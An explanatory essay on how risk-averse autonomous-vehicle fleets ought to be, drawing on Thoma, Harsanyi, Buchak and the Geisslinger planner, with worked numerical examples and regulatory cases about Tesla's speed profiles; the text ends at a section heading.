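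| Encounters | Expected deaths if cars stay | Expected deaths if cars change lanes | Chance that changing lanes kills more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 20 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.01% |

At the largest scale, a planner who chose to stay would almost certainly kill more people. Thoma concludes that being that risk averse would be unreasonable, and that a planner who controls enough similar choices should be risk neutral in each. She sees no inconsistency in letting a single driver choose differently, because the driver never faces the combined choice.

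The number of repetitions needed depends on how close the options are. If the rescue centre took the 34% gamble a hundred times, it would still have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than if it had always taken the certain option. That chance would fall to 1% only after about 27,000 repetitions.

How rare the harm is also matters. A robotaxi fleet makes millions of turns, so minor collisions will happen at close to their expected rate. A disaster expected once in fifty years won't average out this way, so a planner deciding how to guard against it is in much the same position as a single driver.

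### When every car is wrong at once

Thoma's calculation explicitly assumes that the encounters are independent. That's reasonable for some kinds of luck, since one pedestrian stumbling doesn't make another more likely to stumble. But the 0.1% figure would have come from engineers or from the software's own estimate of how fast other cars approach. The whole fleet shares that estimate, so an error in it would affect every car.

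Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk of a crash when changing lanes is 0.05%, and a 10% chance that it is 0.55%. The average is still 0.1%, so the odds in a single encounter are the same as before. Over 100,000 encounters, the average number of deaths from changing lanes is also still 200, but the actual number will be either about 100 or about 1,100.

A risk-neutral planner would still change lanes, because 200 expected deaths is fewer than 300. But the chance of more than 250 deaths has risen from 0.68% to about 10%, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the total varies, has risen from 20 deaths to about 300. More encounters would not average out this risk. Over a million encounters, there would still be a one-in-ten chance of the higher rate, which would mean about 11,000 deaths.

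Thoma's planner could be virtually certain of doing better by changing lanes, but this one can be only 90% sure. The table shows how much that matters to a planner who dislikes large losses and scores each outcome as the square of the number of deaths, so that two deaths count as four and 200 as 40,000. It gives the average score for each option, and lower is better.

| | Stay in lane | Change lanes | The planner's choice |
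|---|---|---|---|
| One encounter | 0.003 | 0.004 | Stay |
| 100,000 independent encounters | about 90,300 | about 40,400 | Change lanes |
| 100,000 encounters with a shared error | about 90,300 | about 130,400 | Stay |

The planner has the same attitude to risk in every row. Repetition made it behave as if it were risk neutral, and the possibility of a shared error reversed that. Squaring is arbitrary, and a planner with a milder dislike of large losses would still change lanes in the last row. Someone who thinks 1,100 deaths are exactly eleven times as bad as 100 can also object that staying in lane leads to 100 more deaths on average. The objection is serious, but it is a direct argument for counting lives equally and no longer relies on the near certainty of a better total.

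The example favors staying in the lane because it assumes that engineers know the risk of staying precisely. If the 0.3% estimate were as uncertain as the estimate for changing lanes, staying could also turn out far worse than expected. Choosing the action that looks more cautious therefore doesn't protect a fleet from correlated failure.

A company would also learn about the crash rate as its cars drove. At the higher rate, it would expect five or six crashes in the first 1,000 lane changes, compared with one in every 2,000 at the lower rate. If it withdrew the rule after three crashes in the first 1,000 lane changes, it would correctly withdraw it about 91% of the time at the higher rate and mistakenly withdraw it about 1.4% of the time at the lower rate. The company would have to ignore hundreds of crashes for deaths to reach 1,100.

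Real crashes are much rarer than in this example, so learning is slower. In the earlier example of a turn across traffic, twelve weeks of driving was barely enough to confirm a crash rate of 1 in 4 million. Some shared errors may also affect many cars within an hour, such as when a power cut switches off a city's traffic lights. The first fix doesn't always work either. Waymo's cars, for example, kept entering closed lanes after a first fix.

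The case for risk neutrality is therefore strongest for dangers that a fleet meets often and has measured well, and weaker for a new behaviour that every car will adopt based on the same simulations. A company can limit the damage from a flaw in that behaviour by releasing it to a few cars first, but this also delays any improvement in safety.

### The case for the rider's perspective

Thoma doesn't think repetition settles the matter. She also considers an argument from liberal neutrality, which says that powerful institutions shouldn't impose one view on questions about which reasonable people disagree. Reasonable people seem to disagree about how much risk to take. A company or government could stay neutral by letting each person decide within their own sphere, as people do with religion or career.

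Responsibility might also be a reason to favour the rider's perspective. If the law held users responsible for what their cars did, it would be unfair for engineers to programme those cars in ways that made sense only for the fleet as a whole. Thoma adds that users are closer to any harm than designers are. They decide to use the car, and they may see the crash and have to live with the memory.

Supporters of user-chosen settings often say that fixed ones would be paternalistic. In the talk, Thoma replies that stopping someone from endangering other people isn't usually paternalism. Overriding a person's reasonable attitude to risk might be, but only if the decision was theirs to make, which is the point in dispute.

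Another difficulty, raised by a reader of Thoma's LSE article, is that if a single person may reasonably choose either option, the rider's perspective doesn't settle which one engineers should programme. They could ask the riders, or they could give every car the most risk-averse of the reasonable attitudes, a rule the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended for choosing on another person's behalf.

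### What happens if everyone chooses

In 2017 Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob", a control that would let people adjust their car's behaviour to match their moral views. Thoma argues that anyone who favours such a control should also let people adjust the car's level of risk aversion, which supporters have usually left out.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in the same year that free choice could leave everyone worse off. People might each pick a selfish setting, which protects those inside the car at others' expense, even though they would all prefer to live among altruistic cars. The numbers below are invented to show how this could happen. They give each owner's yearly risk of death in units of one in a million, Ana's first and Ben's second. A selfish setting lowers its owner's risk by one unit and raises the other owner's by three.

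| | Ben's car is altruistic | Ben's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's car is altruistic | 4, 4 | 7, 3 |
| Ana's car is selfish | 3, 7 | 6, 6 |

Ana lowers her own risk by choosing the selfish setting, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. They both end up with a risk of 6 when they could have had 4. A mandatory altruistic setting would make both of them safer, so each has a reason to vote for it even though neither would choose that setting alone. Bonnefon and colleagues found a similar dilemma when they asked Americans about buying cars.

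Ana and Ben can bargain because each endangers the other. A pedestrian who never uses a robotaxi has no setting to give up in return, and a rider who never walks may see no benefit in the bargain. The mandatory setting would then protect one group while leaving another somewhat worse off, and supporters would have to justify that tradeoff.

Thoma notes that this argument doesn't cover her lane-change case either. In that case, one driver's choice doesn't affect anyone else's odds, and the driver gains nothing from coordination. A risk-averse person who accepted Gogoll and Müller's reasoning in full could still object to a risk-neutral rule.

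### Tesla's driving profiles

Something like an ethical knob already exists in private cars. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. The manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five speed profiles. Sloth stays under the speed limit, Chill keeps to slower lanes, Standard matches the flow of traffic, Hurry goes faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max goes faster still. The system starts in Sloth and then keeps the driver's last choice.

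An earlier version offered Chill, Average and Assertive profiles. According to InsideEVs, these governed following distance, lane changes, rolling stops and the approach to yellow lights. In the Average and Assertive profiles, cars could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without fully stopping, but only if the software detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss rolling stops. Tesla decided to disable them the day after the second meeting. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) records that Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the function. Drivers could choose whether to use it, but the cars all relied on the same software to detect who was at the junction, so one flaw in its detection could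 have affected any of the 53,822 recalled cars.

When Tesla's Mad Max mode appeared in October 2025, NHTSA asked the company for information about it and said "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving and for obeying traffic laws. The agency had opened an investigation that month into 2.9 million Teslas with the driver-assistance system, citing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Those reports concerned the whole system, so they can't show whether cars using bolder profiles crash more. But Tesla told drivers in its release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, that a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed.

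European regulators have been less willing to leave speed to the driver. The version sold in Europe replaces the profiles with a maximum speed and an offset that lets the driver choose how far to exceed the limit, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*. Tesla argues in its defence that the human driver is in control and can take over at any time. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which approved the system in April 2026, also says the driver remains responsible.

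*自动驾驶可以超速？* (周, 2026) reports that Sweden's transport administration was unconvinced, arguing that letting an automated system systematically exceed speed limits could weaken the law and reduce the safety benefits of automation. The article also reports that about 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands had driven 24 million kilometres with the system without a serious accident. That is encouraging, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb it shows only that the rate is probably below one serious accident per 8 million kilometres.

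A Belgian road-safety group later found that the system exceeded the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones around Brussels where the group tested it, and that it tried to pass cyclists illegally (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*). The European Transport Safety Council called on EU governments to reject two of the system's speed functions (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026).

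In November 2026, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum margin over the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). In a 30 km/h zone, the old margin would have allowed 45 km/h and the new one allows 33 km/h. A car has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy at 45 km/h as at 30 km/h, and 1.21 times as much at 33 km/h. EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

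The driver's responsibility does not fully answer the objections in this dispute. It determines who goes to court after a crash and may make some drivers more careful, but a car doing 45 km/h on a 30 km/h street puts a crossing child in more danger than one doing 30, whoever is legally to blame.

In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the petition lists four incidents and no crashes in a fleet of about 1,000 cars. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open an investigation (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). If the allegation is true, Tesla can't reply that an attentive driver was in charge, because nobody inside a robotaxi is driving.

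### Which settings could riders control?

Some driving settings affect little besides how the trip feels, but others, including most of Tesla's profile settings, change the danger to people outside the car.

| Setting | What the rider gains | Who else is in more danger |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler acceleration on a clear road | A smoother ride | Almost nobody |
| Higher speed | A shorter trip | Anyone the car might hit, especially people on foot |
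| Shorter following distance | Fewer cars cutting in | People in the car ahead |
| More frequent lane changes | A shorter trip | Drivers in the next lane |
| Driving through late yellow lights | Less waiting | Crossing traffic and pedestrians |
| Passing cyclists more closely | Less time stuck behind them | The cyclist |

A company could ask whether a rider's change to a setting would alter the chance of injury for anybody outside the car. The answer can depend on where the car is. Suppose a robotaxi starts from rest and has to travel 15 metres to clear an oncoming lane. This takes 3.9 seconds if it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, and 5.5 seconds at half that rate. A rider who chose the gentler setting would spend an extra 1.6 seconds in the path of oncoming cars, so the software would have to wait for a longer gap to keep the danger the same.

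The company could also let riders add caution but not remove it. It would set a minimum gap and clearance for every trip, and a nervous passenger could ask for more. The people behind might have to wait longer, but the oncoming driver would be no worse off. This arrangement respects at least some of the differences among riders that Thoma's neutrality argument relies on, though it doesn't help a rider who is late and would accept less caution.

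Even when riders can choose from a full menu, the company still makes a fleet-wide decision, because it chooses the options and the default. The Driven found that Tesla's Australian version offered every profile up to Hurry but no Mad Max, so Tesla gives drivers more choice in some countries than in others. A company can also predict the total effect of the options it offers. In the earlier turn example, if riders chose five-second gaps for 40% of turns, the fleet would have about eight crashes a year instead of five. The company would have expected those three extra crashes, even though no single rider would have chosen them.

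### Who answers for the result

Thoma's main argument for the fleet perspective is that designers choose for all the cars together. To build a car that was risk averse on its user's behalf, they would have to disregard deaths they could foresee across the fleet. She thinks this would be as hard for them as it is for an owner to live with a car whose choices seem reckless.

Thoma also draws on an argument about luck by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. If two people use identical cars in identical ways and only one car meets a stumbling pedestrian, it seems unfair to blame that car's user and not the other. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would share the responsibility among all users, and Thoma notes that placing it on the company would also avoid the unfairness. If the company is responsible, it has a claim to consider the decision from its own position.

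Saying that companies and users share responsibility doesn't solve the problem, because they would have to agree on the question before they could negotiate an answer. They could ask what one car should do for its rider or what all the cars should do. With either question, one side would have to answer for choices that made sense only from the other side's position.

The fleet perspective also has a political drawback. Before automation, no company or government could decide how thousands of drivers would handle a stumbling pedestrian, and each driver reacted as best they could. A fleet operator can decide this for all its cars, and may choose something a thoughtful driver would reject. Thoma describes this as a significant restructuring of our moral landscape.

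The arguments favour the fleet perspective more clearly for robotaxis than for private cars. The rider neither drives nor supervises, and many of the people at risk are outside the car. When the car drives empty, it has no rider whose risk tolerance could count. The main exception is comfort settings, which can vary by rider without endangering anybody.

The fleet perspective doesn't settle who the planner is. Thoma groups designers with regulators because both can control many cars, but the two may count different costs and benefits. A company will naturally count its revenue and legal costs, and may leave out the time lost by a driver stuck behind one of its cars. A regulator should count that time. So even if both were risk neutral, they could have the cars accept different gaps in traffic.

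Thoma also mentions a form of neutrality that doesn't require individual settings, in which people look for a common rule that each of them could accept from their own point of view. Such a rule is easy to imagine when everyone gains from coordination, as Ana and Ben do. It is harder to imagine in the lane-change case, because a risk-averse person would have to accept a rule that treats risk in a way they reject, for the sake of a total that no individual experiences.

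## Can many people's risks and risk attitudes be combined into one rule?

Anyone setting one rule for a whole fleet has to divide danger among people and combine their attitudes to risk. The first task arises because a car that moves away from a cyclist may move closer to somebody else. The second arises because people in the same danger can disagree about how much of it is worth accepting to save time. Engineers have built and simulated planning software that divides danger. Combining attitudes is harder, and some of the obstacles are mathematical.

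### A planner that counts everyone's risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that estimates a separate risk for each road user near the car. For every candidate path, the planner multiplies the probability of hitting each person by the harm the collision would do, rated from 0 to 1.

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm value comes from a formula fitted to American crash records, which estimates the chance of a serious injury from the two parties' speeds and masses, the angle between them and the point of impact. The formula doesn't use age or sex, but mass matters a great deal. If a 2,000 kg car hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian at 30 mph, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 29 mph and the car's by about 1 mph, so the collision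 can kill the pedestrian while barely jolting the car's occupants.

The planner then works out a risk cost for each path and adds it to the costs of delay and discomfort:

risk cost = W × average risk + E × inequality + M × greatest harm − W × responsibility

Engineers set the weights W, E and M. Inequality is the average difference in risk between any two people. Greatest harm is the worst injury anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely. The responsibility term reduces how much the planner counts the risk to people who helped cause the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule, but that risk always counts for something. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop.

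The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk and rejects any path that exceeds it if another path doesn't. A car might therefore stay behind a group of cyclists because overtaking them would be too dangerous. If every path exceeds the maximum, the planner chooses by risk cost alone, regardless of delay or comfort. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for the maximum.

### Two manoeuvres

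Suppose a car can choose between two manoeuvres, A and B, with the invented risks below. Each number is a probability multiplied by a harm, in arbitrary units.

| | Rider | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

A planner that minimises total risk picks A, and one that protects whoever is worst off picks B. Compared with A, B reduces the pedestrian's risk by three units and adds five to the other two. Some philosophers would be uneasy about A because they object in principle to letting several people's small gains outweigh one person's larger loss.

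A planner that weighs both average risk and inequality could choose either A or B, depending on the weights. The average risk is 2.67 for A and 3.33 for B, while the inequality term is 3.33 for A and 0.67 for B. With equal weights, the terms total 6 for A and 4 for B, so the car chooses B, which has the lower total. It switches to A if inequality has less than a quarter of the weight of average risk. A maximum acceptable risk of 5 would rule out A and leave B, but a maximum of 3.5 would rule out both.

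Here, the worst-off person is the one with the highest risk. The greatest-harm term in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, by contrast, ignores probability. If the car would hit the pedestrian at the same speed in both manoeuvres, that term would be the same for both, even though the pedestrian would be twice as likely to be hit in A.

Responsibility complicates the choice further. If the planner gave the pedestrian's risk half weight because they had stepped out illegally, A's total would fall to 5 and B's to 8.5, widening A's lead. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a car can't always judge blame. A careless pedestrian and one running for their life may look the same to its sensors.

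The safer choice also depends on how often each person is the rider, the cyclist or the pedestrian. Someone who is each of these equally often would have an average risk of 2.67 if cars always chose A and 3.33 if they always chose B. But B would be safer for someone who was on foot in more than about 45% of these encounters and split the rest evenly between riding and cycling. A rule that lowers risk for people who use all three kinds of transport can therefore raise it for people who only walk.

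### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights for the principles. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard planner that didn't consider risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, because most of the others were close to zero.

The ethical planner exposed its own car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed people outside the car to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Those two groups still faced more risk than people in vehicles because a collision would hurt them more. The harm from simulated crashes followed broadly the same pattern, but with few crashes to compare, the advantage for pedestrians and cyclists was no longer clear. The researchers couldn't test the responsibility term because the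 other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo argued that the planner took some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The principles conflict in this way over manoeuvres A and B. A planner can still combine several principles despite such conflicts, but much of the moral judgement then lies in choosing the weights.

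Tolksdorf and colleagues add that a planner should estimate how dangerous a situation is from each person's position. A robotaxi that cuts in from a driver's blind spot may detect that it has enough room, but the driver doesn't know this. Their planner therefore estimates how well others can predict the car's movements. In 683 scenarios, they tested one version that counted only the car's own risk, one that counted only other people's, and one that weighted both equally.

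Compared with the selfish version, the balanced one raised the risk to its own car by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one scenario, the selfish car turned left in front of approaching traffic, while the balanced one waited. The version that ignored the risk to its own car had the worst overall result, because it put that car in considerable danger without making others much safer than the balanced version did.

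Even though it counted other people's risk, the balanced car merged into a narrow gap when others could easily predict its movements. When they couldn't, it waited for a larger one. At least in simulation, this supports Waymo's argument that an assertive car can be safe if it is predictable. But Tolksdorf and colleagues chose the levels of predictability by hand, and their simulated drivers didn't react to the car.

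*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses similar terms in reinforcement learning. Its "ethical" mode penalises both average risk and inequality, and treats all road users equally. Equal treatment is a defensible starting point, but it doesn't determine how much delay to accept for everyone's safety. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes that road users and policymakers may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently.

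Geisslinger and colleagues want a consensus among all road users to determine the weights, and they propose studies that ask people which weights they prefer. People would give many different answers, and somebody would still have to combine them into one setting.

### Average, median, most cautious or veto?

Five people might disagree about how long a gap in oncoming traffic a robotaxi should wait for before turning. The driver behind it might say four seconds, the rider and a courier in the side street five each, an oncoming motorist six, and a pedestrian with a small child ten.

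| Rule | Gap | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 seconds | The pedestrian can raise it to 10 by asking for 30 |
| Median | 5 seconds | Three more drivers who want four seconds lower it to 4.5 |
| Most cautious person | 10 seconds | One person decides for everybody |
| Veto over any change | Any starting gap from 4 to 10 seconds stays | Whoever chose the starting gap wins |

The average takes every answer into account but rewards exaggeration. The median removes that incentive, because the pedestrian gets the same result by asking for 10 seconds or 30. The median would also win a majority vote against any other gap, if everyone prefers gaps closer to their own. But it gives everyone's answer equal weight, regardless of what each person could lose, so impatient drivers in the queue can outvote the pedestrian even though the pedestrian is the one the car might hit.

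Following the most cautious person seems reasonable with five people, but in a city of a million that person probably wants no robotaxis at all. Giving everyone a veto has the same problem if the city has no robotaxis yet, since anyone could keep them out. If the cars are already on the road, a veto protects the company's current setting, because the driver behind would block any longer gap and the pedestrian would block any shorter one.

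None of these rules takes into account why people gave their answers. Two people might both ask for six seconds, one because they overestimate the crash rate and the other because they know it and dread being injured. Accurate figures would change only the first person's answer, so a company that averages uninformed answers includes factual mistakes as well as attitudes to risk. For this reason, *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) defends deference to unanimous preferences only when people are rational and share the same evidence.

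### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining preferences that starts from conditions few people would reject. Each person's preferences must follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, in which a number called utility represents an outcome's value to that person. Society's preferences must follow it too. If everyone prefers one option to another, society must also prefer it. Everyone must use the same probabilities.

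If these conditions hold, society has to rank options by a weighted sum:

society's utility = a₁ × person 1's utility + a₂ × person 2's utility + … + aₙ × person n's utility

The proof relies on the fact that a coin toss between two options has an expected utility exactly halfway between theirs, for each person and for society. If society's utility depends only on individual utilities, and all of them average this way in every such mixture, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities.

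A fleet could use this formula only after choosing the weights, which the theorem leaves open. Suppose Lena would accept a ten-minute delay to avoid a chance of serious injury as small as 1 in 1,000,000, while Omar would accept it only if the chance were at least 1 in 100,000. An injury is then as bad as a million delays for Lena and 100,000 for Omar. If a delay counts equally for both of them, an injury should count as 550,000 delays. If an injury counts equally for both, it should count as about 182,000. Both weightings satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, but the first makes the car about three times as cautious as the second.

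To choose between them, a planner would have to compare how bad a delay or an injury is for Lena with how bad it is for Omar, and their choices under risk don't reveal that. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* raises a related doubt, which the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection". Unless the utility numbers measure well-being, as Harsanyi thought they did, adding them up may not show what is best for people overall.

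Dietrich (2025) argues that Harsanyi's interpretation implicitly assumes that society is neutral about risks to well-being, and so overrules people who are not neutral. Dietrich proposes that society instead adopt people's average attitude to such risks. This respects people's preferences more than imposing neutrality does, but it still gives a very cautious person a setting they would reject.

The theorem also has an awkward consequence for correlated failure. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, either independently or because of a shared software flaw that will kill all of them or nobody. If people care only about their own odds, each will be indifferent between the two cases. In the usual version of the theorem, society must be indifferent when everyone in it is, so Harsanyi's planner must be indifferent too. The planner in the earlier lane-change example, who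 scored deaths by their square, would strongly prefer independent risks. Anyone who shares that planner's fear of mass accidents has to show either that people care about more than their own odds or that society may sometimes depart from their unanimous view.

### When everyone prefers the worse result

Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to follow expected utility theory. In 2020 the philosopher Simon Blessenohl asked what happens when people's attitudes to risk differ more than that theory allows. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (Cibinel, 2022) describes the resulting dilemma: it seems that we must sometimes choose either an option that everyone likes less than an alternative or one that is sure to turn out worse than an alternative.

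An invented case shows how this can happen. Mara is risk averse and would rather save four minutes for certain than take an even chance of saving ten or none. Noel is risk neutral. A minute is worth the same to both. The road ahead is equally likely to be clear or blocked. The table gives the minutes each would save under each of two fleet settings.

| | Road clear | Road blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Setting X | Mara 4, Noel 10 | Mara 4, Noel 0 |
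| Setting Y | Mara 10, Noel 4.5 | Mara 0, Noel 4.5 |

Mara prefers X because it is certain to save her four minutes. Noel also prefers X because it saves him five minutes on average, compared with 4.5 with Y. But Y is certain to save the two of them half a minute more in total. With either setting, one person (Noel with X, Mara with Y) saves ten minutes if the road is clear and nothing if it is blocked. The other person saves 4.5 minutes with Y but only four with X, whether or not the road is clear. A planner who treats Mara and Noel as equals therefore knows in advance that Y will produce the better result and that both of them would vote against it.

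Repetition makes this problem less serious for small stakes. Over 200 trips, Mara would save 800 minutes with X and about 1,000 with Y, with only about a 0.2% chance of saving less with Y. If she thought about the whole year, she would probably choose Y, and the two of them would no longer agree. Rare harms such as serious injuries don't average out like this.

Cibinel replied in 2022 by accounting for people's attitudes through the complaints they could make about a choice. In the 2024 article, he argues that requiring everyone to follow expected utility theory wouldn't remove the underlying conflict. In his example, two people have a moderate illness. One medicine will completely cure one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and leave the other ill. A second medicine is certain to give both a partial recovery.

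If both patients like taking risks, respecting their wishes means choosing the coin toss, and if both are risk averse, it means choosing partial recovery. But the coin toss always leaves one person well and the other ill. To respect both pairs of patients, we would have to judge that result better than two partial recoveries when the patients like risk and worse when they are risk averse, although the health outcomes are the same for both pairs. Cibinel concludes that people's well-being can't be all that matters if we want to respect their attitudes to risk.

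He also proves that any theory that gives weight to those attitudes has one of two problems. Either it fails to respect well-being in at least one important way, or it gives some people's well-being priority because of their attitudes to risk, even when no risk is involved. Mara could then get priority over Noel, or the reverse, even when everyone knows exactly what will happen. Most people would find risk attitudes a strange reason for a robotaxi to let one of them go first in such a case.

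### Why groups can share money risks but not injuries

A group can combine its members' risk attitudes more easily when only money is at stake. In 1968 the economist Robert Wilson analysed what he called a syndicate, a group that makes a joint decision under uncertainty and shares the payoff. If the members share the payoff efficiently, the group's risk tolerance is the sum of theirs.

Suppose an investment returns £100 on average, with a standard deviation of £500. In a common model, a person values it at its average return minus a deduction for risk, which is the variance divided by twice their risk tolerance. Someone with a tolerance of £1,000 values it at −£25 and someone with a tolerance of £500 values it at −£150, so both would turn it down on their own. Together they have a tolerance of £1,500 and value it at about £17. If the first takes two-thirds and the second takes one-third,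 their shares are worth about £11 and £6 to them, so both would accept.

The syndicate therefore tolerates more risk than any of its members, which would be impossible under an average, median or veto rule. Pratt and Zeckhauser later showed that groups sharing money risks can have good reasons for behaviour that looks surprising. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected Wilson's main result for members who disagree about the odds, showing in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* that they don't always have to split the payoff by a straight-line formula like the one above.

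A robotaxi company can share repair bills and legal costs among its investors, insurers and customers, so it has good reason to be close to risk neutral about them. Delay can also be partly shared, since a fleet can sometimes make ten people wait one minute each instead of making one person wait ten.

An injury can't be divided among people the way a financial loss can. A planner can spread the chance of an injury by giving three people one unit of risk each instead of giving one person three, but if the injury happens, one person still suffers all of it. Compensation shares the financial loss but not the pain. A company that treated bodily harm like a repair bill would therefore take more risk than sharing could justify to the people exposed to it. This doesn't prove that the fleet should be risk averse about injuries, only that Wilson's argument for taking more risk doesn't apply to them.

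### Buchak's formula

Lara Buchak has developed a different account of rational caution, called risk-weighted expected utility. It allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes without valuing those outcomes any differently. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, the formula is:

value = utility of the worse outcome + r(p) × (utility of the better outcome − utility of the worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is a function describing the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) equals p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, the person is risk averse, because a possible improvement gets less weight than its probability. With more than two outcomes, the formula starts with the utility of the worst one and adds each further improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

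In the earlier example, the rescue centre could save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. If r(p) = p², the gamble's value is 0.25 × 3, or 0.75, so the centre saves the one. It would take the gamble only if the chance of success were above about 58%.

For someone with the same function, a small chance of a crash counts almost exactly twice as much as it would for a risk-neutral person. In the earlier turn across traffic, they would wait for the six-second gap if they thought a crash was worse than about 7,400 hours of delay, while the threshold for a risk-neutral person would be about 14,800 hours. The car would therefore make the same choice for this risk-averse person as for a risk-neutral person who thinks crashes are twice as bad.

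In Thoma's dual-carriageway case, the same function roughly doubles the weight of both dangers, so changing lanes still looks better than staying. A function that fell more steeply just below certainty could favour staying. We therefore can't tell what a car should do just from knowing that it should be risk averse in Buchak's sense; we also need to know the shape of the function.

### Choosing for people whose attitude is unknown

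A fleet rarely knows the risk attitudes of the people it passes. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) sets out the main options for someone choosing for another person. The chooser might be free to use any reasonable attitude to risk, might have to use one particular attitude, or might have to defer to that person's own. Buchak would defer to the person's attitude if it is known, and otherwise use the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable.

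This rule is attractive for a doctor treating one unconscious patient, because the doctor has no right to assume the patient would have been willing to gamble, even though they might have been. It is also better than following the most cautious person in a city, because it excludes unreasonable caution. But someone still has to decide where reasonable caution ends. If r(p) were p¹⁰ instead of p², the car would weight a rare crash at about ten times its probability instead of about twice, and a company can't use the formula to decide which of those attitudes is too extreme.

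When a car chooses for several people, the rule can produce conflicting results. In the earlier choice between manoeuvres, A is safer for the rider and the cyclist, while B is safer for the pedestrian. Making the car more cautious for everyone wouldn't settle the choice, because each cautious person would favour the manoeuvre that protects them.

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) combines them by imagining that people choose without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. If they are risk averse, they will give extra weight to the worst position. With r(p) = p² and three people, the highest of the three risks gets five-ninths of the weight, the middle one three-ninths and the lowest one-ninth. Manoeuvre A then has a weighted risk of 3.78 and B has 3.56, so B narrowly wins, although A has the lower total. People whose risk aversion is low enough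 that r(⅔) is above one half would choose A.

In this approach, an attitude to risk also determines how to divide danger among people. Buchak (2026) argues that taking a risk for another person and distributing benefits and burdens among people are closely related problems. A planner who accepted this could simplify the work by using one function for both.

Buchak's critics doubt that the connection holds. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the assumption that people designing a social contract should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. A pedestrian who never rides in robotaxis could reasonably agree with him. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that extending Buchak's approach to uncertain options leads to choices that violate the unanimous preferences of rational people and choices that guarantee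 a worse distribution. Mara and Noel's case suggests that it would be hard to avoid both problems at once with other methods.

The cautious option is even harder to identify when delay can also harm someone. Suppose a robotaxi on a narrow street is blocking a fire engine on its way to a burning building. The car could wait for a pedestrian to finish crossing, or it could creep around them and let the engine through. Waiting is the cautious choice for the pedestrian, but a risk-averse planner acting only for someone in the building would move the car, because the worst outcome for that person is a late fire engine.

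## What does regulatory cost-benefit analysis say about driving caution?

When people disagree about how long a robotaxi should wait, somebody has to decide how much each person's view counts. Regulators who use cost-benefit analysis estimate what the people affected would pay for more safety and for shorter journeys. They then add up the amounts, counting each dollar equally no matter who would pay it, and favour the option with the larger total.

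This fills the gap left by Harsanyi's theorem. In the earlier example, a serious injury was as bad as a million ten-minute delays for Lena and 100,000 for Omar. If both value their time at $20 an hour, ten minutes is worth about $3.33, so avoiding an injury is worth about $3.3 million to Lena and $333,000 to Omar. A regulator would use the average, about $1.8 million, which is equivalent to 550,000 ten-minute delays. This is the more cautious of the example's two weightings because it treats money, rather than injury, as equally important to both people.

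### The value of a statistical life

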